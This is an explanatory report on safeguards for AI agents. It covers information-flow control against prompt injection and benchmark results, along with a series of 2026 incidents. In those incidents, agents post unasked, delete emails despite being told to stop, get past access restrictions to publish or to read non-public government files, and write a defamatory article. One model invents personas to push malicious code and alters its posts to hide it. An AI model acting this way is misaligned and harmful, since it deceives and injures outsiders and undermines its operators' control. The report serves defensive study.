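The join's integrity label is untrusted if either input is untrusted. Its confidentiality label is the intersection of the two inputs' sets of readers, so only someone who may read both inputs may read the result.

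Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks the labels against a policy. A tool may send data if every recipient is a permitted reader. It may also send data if the agent read nothing untrusted in reaching the decision to send and the recipient came from a trusted source. The program blocks any other send or asks a person to approve it.

Take the food company's customer list. The owner and the sales manager may read it. A packaging supplier has sent an email that all three may read, and because it came from outside, its label is "untrusted". The agent reads both and writes a note. The permitted readers of the note are

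{owner, sales manager} ∩ {owner, sales manager, supplier} = {owner, sales manager}

and the note is untrusted. If the agent tries to send it to the sales manager, the check passes, because he is in the set. If the agent tries to send it to the supplier, the check fails, however innocent the note looks and whatever reason the agent gives. A single email addressed to both of them would fail as well. The outcome changes if the agent has read only the owner's request and the list:

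| What the agent has read | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer list and supplier's email | Sales manager | Allowed, because he may read the list |
| Customer list and supplier's email | Supplier | Blocked |
| Customer list and owner's request | Sales manager | Allowed |
| Customer list and owner's request to send it to the supplier | Supplier | Allowed, because the owner chose it and nothing untrusted had a part in the decision |

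A single outside email makes everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. Both FIDES and CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind (2025), reduce this problem by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool or to a second model that has no tools. CaMeL determines its sequence of actions from the user's request, and nothing the tools later return can change that sequence. FIDES lets the planning model read a variable's contents when necessary, but the model's context counts as untrusted from then on.

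A check that ran only before tool calls would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot didn't call a tool to send the data. It wrote an answer, and the browser sent the data. The labels would have suited this case, since a stranger's email was untrusted and the internal files had a limited set of readers. But the operator would also have to treat the displayed answer as a way for data to leave, and apply the same rule to any web address in it.

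### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks in banking, workplace messaging, travel and office work. Some of the emails, files and web pages the agents read contain planted instructions. Researchers report how often the attacker achieves their goal and how many legitimate tasks the agent completes.

Costa and colleagues found that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every attack in the benchmark. With the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded against all the designs they tested, including FIDES, so the protection came from the checks and not from how the agent planned. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used the model GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner because it hid data in variables.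 Both models are now old, and a better one might complete more tasks, but the checks don't depend on the model's skill.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that CaMeL provably prevents planted instructions from choosing the agent's actions and sensitive data from flowing where the policy forbids. According to Kolluri and colleagues, systems such as CaMeL and FIDES lose up to 30% of completed tasks. That loss is consistent with FIDES's gains if, as seems likely, the gains are measured against a basic planner under the same checks and the loss against an agent with no checks.

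*SPA* (2026) reports a starker result for an agent that plans its work before carrying it out. Four attacks, all in the banking tasks, succeeded without flow control, and none succeeded in 949 attack runs with it. But flow control also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, a loss of nearly half. The flow-control check rejected about 53% of the runs, typically because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. A plan to read an invoice and then pay the amount on it would do this.

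Other designs recover some of the loss. The agent in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's messaging tasks as CaMeL with policies enforced. Its helper models can keep using tools after reading untrusted data, as long as the labels permit each call. PRUDENTIA shows the agent the labels and rules so that it can plan around them, and it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help. *Sightline* (2026) addresses "label creep", in which a result inherits strict labels from inputs that had no effect on it. It estimates which inputs contributed and drops the labels of the rest. In a comparison with seven other methods, it removed the most label creep and kept the labels on almost all the data involved in attacks. A wrong estimate can still remove a label that should have stopped a leak.

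PROVISO, from Yan and colleagues, goes further in that direction. It also separates what the user and operator supplied from what the agent read elsewhere, but it has no fixed rule. In Yan and colleagues' example, a user wants a bill paid into one account, but a line in the bill names another. The agent may take the amount from the bill, but not the account. PROVISO compares the agent's proposed course of action with an alternative and chooses the one that its training on past outcomes rates higher. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time. The agent completed 87.63% of tasks without attacks and 85.41% under attack. This is far more than *SPA* reports with flow control, but the two tests used different agents, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

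The completion rate doesn't measure the extra work PROVISO requires of the operator. The operator needs labelled examples from its own setting to train PROVISO. In this test, both courses of action also had to be run first in a copy of the environment that could be restored afterwards. The researchers used a single language model as the agent and didn't try attacks designed to defeat PROVISO.

Statistically, 0 successes in 949 runs and a rate of 0.28% are closer than they look. If the runs were independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ 949, or 0.32%. What separates the two is the reason for the low number. A rule-based check blocks every forbidden flow that it sees, so it fails when a label is wrong or when data leaves by a path that it doesn't cover. A learned controller can fail on any input that resembles a legitimate one, and attackers can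 keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.28% chance, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be

1 − 0.9972¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94

An attacker who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer.

### Objections to flow control

As Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantees depend on someone having written the labels and policies correctly. They say the two rules in the worked example, together with free use of harmless tools, are enough for most practical situations. That is plausible, but correct labels are harder to get. The researchers added the labels on the benchmarks, and nobody at a small food company has that job. The obvious source is the files' existing sharing settings. But if somebody once shared the customer list too widely, so that everyone in the office can open it, the check will let the agent send it to any of them. None of these experiments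 measured how often real labels are wrong, so operators can't get a usable failure probability from them.

Critics also object that flow control stops agents from completing some tasks. Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair, because benchmarks score agents without flow control as though they worked alone, when in practice these agents often ask a person to approve every consequential action. They say it would be fairer to count how many approvals an agent needs. On that measure, even a basic form of flow control cut approvals by up to a factor of 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks, and PRUDENTIA cut them by up to a further factor of 1.9 compared with FIDES. In their example, a harmless outside email lists ten jobs, and a person can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is a good reply for a company that already has someone approving actions,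 but it doesn't help one that wants its agent to work overnight, when a blocked task would stay undone.

Qu and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that these systems trust their tools. A permitted call to an image generator, for example, passes the check even if the generator's code also reads a password file and sends it away. Operators increasingly install add-ons written by strangers, and Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 add-ons that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. An outbound allowlist could still block the hidden transmission if it covered the machine on which the tool ran, which is a good reason to have both safeguards and to enforce them in separate places.

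Finally, flow control does not stop a user from sending the wrong data. If the food company's owner tells the agent to send the customer list to the supplier, the agent sends it. The designers intended this, because the owner is entitled to share the list. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting the agent ask users to lower a file's secrecy in general, but decided against it. They argue that whether it is right to share private data depends on the situation, so a person should approve the particular message. This requires some way to hold the message until it is approved.

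The same exception also lets the agent's own errors through. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misread a request even when all its data is trusted. Suppose the owner asks the agent to send the price list to the supplier, and it attaches the customer list instead. The agent has read nothing untrusted, so the exception allows the send as the owner's decision. The food company could block this mistake by removing the exception and requiring every recipient to be a permitted reader, but the owner would then have to change a file's label each time she wanted to share it with someone new.

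## Confidential data exposed with no attacker: Meta, OpenAI and an Australian portal

An agent can expose confidential data without an attacker, for example by attaching the wrong list to a genuine email. In 2026, agents working for Meta and OpenAI exposed or opened non-public information in three incidents where nobody had planted an instruction. At Meta, an employee followed an agent's bad advice. An OpenAI model published a result it was supposed to keep inside the company, and another OpenAI agent opened internal files on an Australian government website.

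### Bad advice on a staff forum at Meta

In March, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The answer was meant only for the engineer, but the agent posted it on the forum without asking for approval, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), which followed an earlier report in The Information. An employee acted on the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could open company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

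Neither The Verge nor The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes the advice or the change the employee made. Meta told reporters that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder adds that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made the data public. Outsiders can't check either claim, just as they couldn't check Microsoft's logs after EchoLeak. The exposure was less serious than a leak to strangers because only Meta staff could have opened the data.

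A provider counting the agent's actions would have counted one post. As far as anyone has reported, the post contained no confidential data, so a data-loss-prevention rule would have found nothing to match, and information-flow control would have let colleagues read it. The employee's action exposed the data, and limits on the agent's account don't count what employees do. Each of these safeguards therefore has a probability of failure on demand of 1 in this scenario.

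The month before, Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, was running an agent on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. According to The Decoder, the agent deleted her emails against clear instructions and continued when she told it to stop. Here, a cap on deletions could have limited the loss, because it grew with every message deleted.

### What Meta's reply answers

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that a human could have given the same bad advice. Clayton said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, as shown by a footer labelling it as one and by the employee's own reply in the thread. He added that nothing would have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or made other checks.

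Much of this is fair. The agent didn't change anyone's access, and removing its technical permissions would not have helped. Meta's systems let an employee expose sensitive data after reading a forum post, which was a weakness regardless of who wrote the post. The footer shows that the agent did not pass itself off as a colleague.

The reply doesn't explain why the agent posted at all. The engineer had asked for an analysis, and publishing it was a separate act with its own consequences. The Verge also notes that a person might have tested the advice further before sharing it, though it is unclear whether the engineer meant to post the answer anyway.

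Nor does the reply deal with frequency. Suppose that a helpful colleague answers 200 questions a year and an agent answers 5,000, that both are wrong 2% of the time, and that readers act on one wrong answer in ten without checking it. All these figures are invented. The number of harmful changes each year would be

colleague: 200 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.4

agent: 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 10

So even if the agent is no worse than a person on any one question, it can cause 25 times as many accidents by answering more questions.

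Clayton's last point relies on the employee to catch bad advice. Checking can work, but people usually ask for advice because they don't know the answer, so they are badly placed to notice a wrong one. The footer doesn't help much, because if it appears under every answer the agent posts, readers can't use it to work out which ones need checking.

### Harm that passes through a person

Operators usually try to contain an agent by limiting its permissions. The Meta case shows a gap in that approach, because an agent that writes to people can also lead them to do whatever their own permissions allow.

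Suppose the food company's agent can't change the sharing settings on any file. The office manager asks it how to let the packaging supplier see a delivery schedule. The agent tells her to share the whole folder with anyone who has the link, and she does. The folder also holds the customer list. The agent has sent her one message, used none of its outside email quota and changed no settings.

The mistake could also weaken information-flow control, an otherwise unrelated safeguard, if that control takes its labels from the files' sharing settings.

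At Meta, a review before posting would have stopped the agent from publishing its answer without being asked. The engineer might still have missed the error and approved the bad advice, because it is easy to approve a plausible answer to someone else's question.

Separate approval for access changes is closer to the harm. Someone responsible for sensitive data has to approve any change that would give more people access to it before the change is made. This works the same whether the bad idea came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual. In the invented example, an approver who missed one bad change in ten would reduce the agent's ten accidents a year to one.

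But the approver has to judge the change on its own merits. If the same forum post convinces her, her approval and the employee's check fail together, and their failure probabilities can no longer be multiplied. Under Bridges and colleagues' rule that a team may appear only once in a scenario, the approver would come from another team. Showing her a list of the people who would gain access would help, because she could judge it without understanding the technical question.

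### A pull request on a public repository

In OpenAI's case, a model didn't follow an instruction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes problems with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model being trained. OpenAI named the method PowerCool.

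The researchers had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions tell entrants to submit results on GitHub as a pull request, a proposal to change a project. The model followed the contest's instructions and opened pull request 287 on the public repository. To do so, it got past a restriction on outside access where earlier models had given up.

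OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but several contestants had already seen it and used the method. Six later record submissions cite it, with records ranging from 3,030 training steps down to 2,890. Another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, made one of the six while the company Prime Intellect was testing it on the same contest. Opus found the pull request, built on its method and credited it.

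OpenAI doesn't describe any loss from this, and it has since discussed the method publicly, so the harm was probably small. The contest may even have benefited. But closing the pull request didn't undo the disclosure to people who had already read the method, and it wouldn't have done so if the pull request had exposed an unreleased product or a customer's code instead.

The agent's single pull request would have used about 0.2% of GitHub's hourly limit on creating content. Push protection scans for credentials, and a training schedule doesn't look like one. The pull request reached every reader of the repository, and those readers passed the method on.

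Although nobody attacked the model, the mechanism resembles a prompt injection. While working, the model found instructions to publish and followed them over its operator's instruction. Information-flow control suits this case better than the Meta one. The contest's instructions came from outside, so the system would label them "untrusted", and the public was not permitted to read the result. A check on the pull request would have blocked it, provided the model could reach GitHub only through that check.

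The nearest safeguard was a review before posting. At Meta, the reviewer would have had to spot a technical mistake. Here the reviewer only needed to know that results were supposed to go to Slack, so almost anyone on the project could have refused a GitHub submission at a glance. However, the review would have to control the only route to GitHub, because this model kept looking for ways around restrictions.

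OpenAI instead paused access to the model after this and other incidents, then trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, because its models had been worse at that. It also added a monitor that checks everything the model has done so far, rather than one action at a time, and can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

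That is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no catch rate, and a small set of known failures wouldn't yield a reliable one. The monitor would also have to pause the model before it opened the pull request, because a minute later the method would already be public.

### Non-public files on a Medicare portal

The third agent took information from another organization's system. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an unreleased model to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from government emails and text messages, the agent first tried unsuccessfully to access non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, offers it mainly to researchers who want aggregate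 figures.

The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent got past the refusals and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI later told the agency the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

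The agent opened the files early on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. Nearly three months passed before the agency heard about it:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
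| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts the recommendations of a review | 144 |

OpenAI found the incident while searching its past training and test runs, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company then spent 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips, and the agency's staff saw the message about a day and a half later.

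At the hearing in Sydney, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he said the company should have handled its responsibilities better and had learnt to inform people even when it knew only part of the story. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, though only some of the data was non-public.

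### Why the agent's own limits did not matter

OpenAI hasn't published how many requests its agent sent to the portal. Finding the way in may have taken many, but listing some files, reading parts of a few and writing one could take fewer than ten, and a portal that lets researchers download tables has to allow that many. A limit on refused requests would have been more suitable than a limit on all requests, since the agent kept going after the server refused its requests. But it would have worked only if the agent had to fail many times before it succeeded.

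An allowlist at OpenAI's end would probably have included the portal, because the task was to find spending figures and the portal publishes them. The list couldn't have blocked internal files while allowing public tables on the same server. Rules on outgoing data wouldn't have applied, because the agent was bringing data in.

The nearest safeguard was the data owner's access control, in which the server checks whether the person or program requesting a file may read it. This check doesn't depend on the agent or its operator, and it happens before any data leaves. The portal's check failed. The Institute of Health and Welfare's seems to have worked, since the same agent on the same task didn't get its non-public data. One attempt at each site can't establish a failure rate, and the timeline doesn't explain why the portal's check failed. But the agent was the same both times, so the difference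 probably lay in the owners' systems.

The portal was dated, and the minister responsible asked for its data to move to data.gov.au, the government's better-protected site for open data. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that in late September the government also ordered departments to review the security of their outdated systems. Both steps address the safeguard that failed. An owner can also keep internal files off a public server, so that a flaw in the server exposes only what was already public.

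Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. The advice is sound, though it is uncomfortable coming from the company whose agent broke in and doesn't excuse that company. An owner's access control works against every agent, including those whose operators have bad intentions or never check their logs.

OpenAI has also changed its monitoring. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon describes an alarm that goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this had let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is far better than 83 days. An owner who hears quickly can close the hole before someone else uses it, but by then the agent has already read the files.

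### What the Australian government has found since

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the government's response. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* attribute the incident to "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task" and list reporting duties, information-sharing, the adequacy of existing law and the security of government networks as matters for the review to consider. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations but hasn't released the full report, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. He described the incident's direct implications as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

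The recommendations include compulsory reporting. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell the owner of a breached system. The government also plans a regulator that can impose penalties, and it is considering making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed. It intends to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

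Whether OpenAI broke existing law is unsettled. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also asserts that the agent broke no current law, but Albanese didn't answer directly when reporters asked him about that.

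## Articles and messages aimed at outsiders: the matplotlib attack and the UK test runs

An agent can also harm people outside the company by writing about them or to them. These people have no account with the operator, never agreed to deal with its agent and can't change its settings. In February 2026 an agent published an article attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. In July, agents that the British government was testing tried to deceive people who knew nothing about the tests.

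### The article about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. His work includes deciding which changes from outsiders to accept. Willison (2026) reports that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request offering a small speed improvement. The code was clearly machine-written, and the account seemed to belong to an agent on OpenClaw, the platform Summer Yue of Meta had used. Shambaugh closed the request. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the task was open only to human contributors.

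The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to an article on its own blog that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's claim that he had closed the request because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome. This was partly true, since he had refused the code because an agent wrote it. But Shambaugh says the agent's article also contained obviously invented facts and calls it defamatory. A filter scanning for abusive words would have had trouble telling the fair complaint from the false parts.

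Shambaugh later pieced together the agent's GitHub activity and published it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. It published the 1,100-word article eight hours in and posted an apology before the 59 hours ended, but it left the article up.

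A second false text followed when the news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed to Shambaugh several quotations he had never written. Shambaugh guesses that the reporters asked a chatbot for quotations and that it made some up because his blog blocks AI programs. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations and withdrew the article. Neither the agent nor its operator was involved, and no limit on the agent's account could have prevented this once the first article was public.

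Shambaugh was unusually well placed to defend himself. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers' lists, and he could spend hours that day writing a reply. He also knew that the author was an AI agent, so he didn't have to worry that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He thinks his reply has worked for now, but doubts that the next thousand people targeted will be as ready.

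GitHub's limits had no bearing on the attack, which took one comment and one upload.

### What the operator had set up

Six days after the article appeared, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In an account that Shambaugh reprints in The Shamblog, the operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator said they had told the agent to find bugs in open-source projects, fix them and submit the fixes, and to set its own reminders to check and reply to messages. They had also told it to blog about its work so that they could follow its progress without getting messages from it.

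The operator supervised the agent very little. When it reported that somebody had commented on its code, they usually told it to respond by itself and not to ask them. They say they did not order the article or read it before the agent published it. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to "act more professional".

The agent ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of its host, and had its own accounts. This kept the operator's personal files from leaking but didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could attack him from its own GitHub account. The food company could make the same mistake by relying on a separate laptop and mailbox for its agent. The company's accounts would be safer, but the agent could still send an insulting email to a customer.

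The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A monitor at any one of them would have had only part of the record to judge.

OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file contained instructions to have strong opinions, "call things out", not back down when it was right, and champion free speech. Its one general rule was not to be obnoxious or leak private information. Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly because it is so ordinary. It contained no order to do harm and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get past a model's safety training.

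The agent could also edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech appeared. An instruction in the file required the agent to tell its user about any change, but this safeguard depended on the agent complying. A rule in such a file therefore fails the tests of access security and management of change.

### How much the agent did by itself

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that it was the work of a person pretending to be an agent.

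Several things support the first explanation. The agent researched and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words each faster than a person could have. Its writing looked machine-made, while the operator's post had spelling mistakes and a different voice. A troll would probably not have stopped after one attack or had the agent apologise.

However, most information about the instructions comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part. Nobody has published logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub. 404 Media also raises a more general doubt, since people had posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network supposedly reserved for agents. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people were responsible for 54% of the activity there.

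The 59 hours of steady work are good evidence that software was running, but weaker evidence that it chose its own target, because the record would look almost the same if an operator had typed one sentence naming the target in the seventh hour.

Shambaugh argues that it matters little to anyone else whether the agent or its operator started the attack, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. He is right about the injury to him, but choosing a safeguard requires considering the two cases separately. Requiring the operator to approve each article before publication might have stopped an attack that the agent began, but not one that the operator wanted. On Shambaugh's odds, the probability that this requirement would have prevented the article is therefore at most 0.75. The real figure would be lower, since this operator had told the agent to stop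 asking.

### The UK test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do, including how well they can carry out cyber attacks. In July 2026 it gave agents puzzles in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, with seven models and two such networks. In ten runs an agent went outside the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 of these unsanctioned actions, almost all by Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only approved organisations could use:

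| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3%. The clean record of the other five models says less than it seems to, because they shared only 44 runs. If each of those runs had carried the same risk as a run with GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour would still have been

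(34/35)⁴⁴ ≈ 0.28

Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. After failing to solve the puzzle by permitted means, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people, used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and wrote to people directly. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent altered its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same puzzle, and some of those agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

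Several conditions made this more likely than in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. Some tasks also had faulty instructions that ruled out the only intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with such instructions. But agents also went outside the test in some runs with correct instructions, so the faults don't explain every case.

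The 21% therefore can't be used as a failure rate for an agent that answers a food company's mail. But the tests do show that an agent may deceive strangers without being told to when deception looks useful for its task.

### What stopped the harm

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent then kept going until it reached the run's text limit.

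AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They responded quickly, stopping all the runs within about an hour of noticing, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the agents. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance separated failure from success.

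A careful maintainer is a safeguard against malicious code, because the code does nothing to the project until somebody accepts it. He cannot protect himself from a message in the same way, because by the time he decides that the sender is lying, he has already read it and spent time on it, and an abusive message would have had its effect.

AISI has since built finer controls on internet access, and added monitoring that can block an action during a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI (2026) says a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During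 Testing* that detection after the fact will not be enough.

AISI also arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the incident. AISI was still sharing the transcripts with METR when it published its analysis in October, and METR doesn't appear to have published any findings since. METR's 5 November report is a separate one about Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

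### Whether the agent could have checked itself

Later experiments at AISI give reason to doubt that an operator can do without outside controls by telling the agent to consider, before it writes to anyone, whether the message could hurt a real person.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They took a summary of the agent's work up to then and added facts, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. A program without internet access simulated all the replies, so nobody outside could be harmed.

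With about four added facts, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with 16 added facts, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, or 12%, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The model was also already mid-attack, with its filters off, so an instruction at the start of an ordinary task may well work better. The researchers note that operators would normally put one in the prompt.

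In these runs the model often called the maintainer a simulated character, for poor reasons. One was that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. The same argument could mislead a second program that reads the agent's reasoning, so an analyst couldn't treat that program as independent of the agent.

Newer models did better. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum, the two organisations disagree about why newer models improved. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. If so, the improvement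 might not carry over to an agent with a real mailbox.

### AI Village's unsolicited emails

In a milder case, agents in the AI Village experiment sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in late 2025, by the organisers' count. This required neither disabled filters nor a cyber attack. The non-profit Sage runs the experiment, giving language models their own computers and Google Workspace accounts, setting them a shared goal and letting anyone watch. Most of the emails contained errors or invented claims, and many never reached anyone because the agents had made up the addresses.

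On Christmas Day, an agent there with the goal of doing kind deeds sent an unsolicited thank-you note to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike was furious and said so publicly. Adam Binksmith, one of the organisers, replied that the organisers had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email and probably should have done so sooner. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time.

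He is probably right about the time, since deleting one email takes seconds. But the recipients hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, and a charity could lose far more than a few seconds if it believed an invented claim. The emails came to about 21 a day, which would have been about 1% of Google's daily limit even if a single mailbox had sent them all.

The new instruction addresses the behaviour directly and takes the organisers almost no effort. It should make unwanted emails rarer, but it isn't an independent layer of protection because it depends on the agents following it.

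### Removal by platforms

Platforms such as GitHub forbid abuse in their terms of service and can delete posts and close accounts. In the UK case, AISI notified GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms. AISI and GitHub then worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had interacted with.

Terms of service don't stop a first post, because the platform normally publishes it before anyone reviews it. Somebody then has to notice the post and report it, and the platform has to decide whether it breaks a rule. That decision is fairly clear for malicious code but harder for an angry article about a rejected pull request, because people are allowed to complain about one another and a moderator would have to investigate to find out which statements were false.

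Removal does reduce the number of later readers. Suppose 60 people an hour read a false article about one of the food company's suppliers:

removal after 3 hours: 60 × 3 = 180 readers

removal after 6 days: 60 × 144 = 8,640 readers

In this example, which uses invented figures, fast removal would prevent about 98% of the readings. Removal can therefore count as a protection layer against thousands of people reading the article, but not against the supplier's bank being one of the 180 readers in the first hour.

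Deleting an article does not remove quotations that other sites have already published. Closing the agent's account also has limited effect, because the agent can try to open another. The agent in the UK tests considered taking on a new identity after people challenged its code.

Victims may not want everything removed. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, to preserve a public record of the attack. Instead of deleting a harmful post, a platform could hide it from the public and keep a copy for the victim and investigators.

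### Recipient allowlists

Unlike removal, a recipient allowlist, such as the one in the Amazon SES sandbox, blocks a message before anyone outside has seen it. If AI Village's mail server had allowed messages only to the organisers and to people who had agreed to hear from the agents, none of the 300 emails would have reached a stranger.

The list has to cover every channel the agent can use. In the UK tests, agents reached people through GitHub, email and an online file-transfer service, so a list that covered only email would have left the other two open.

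AISI had granted internet access so the agents could download tools. An operator with the same need could allow downloads from a few sites and block logins, form submissions and uploads. As EchoLeak showed, this wouldn't fully protect confidential data, but it should be better at stopping messages to people, because a request that only fetches a page rarely delivers text to anyone.

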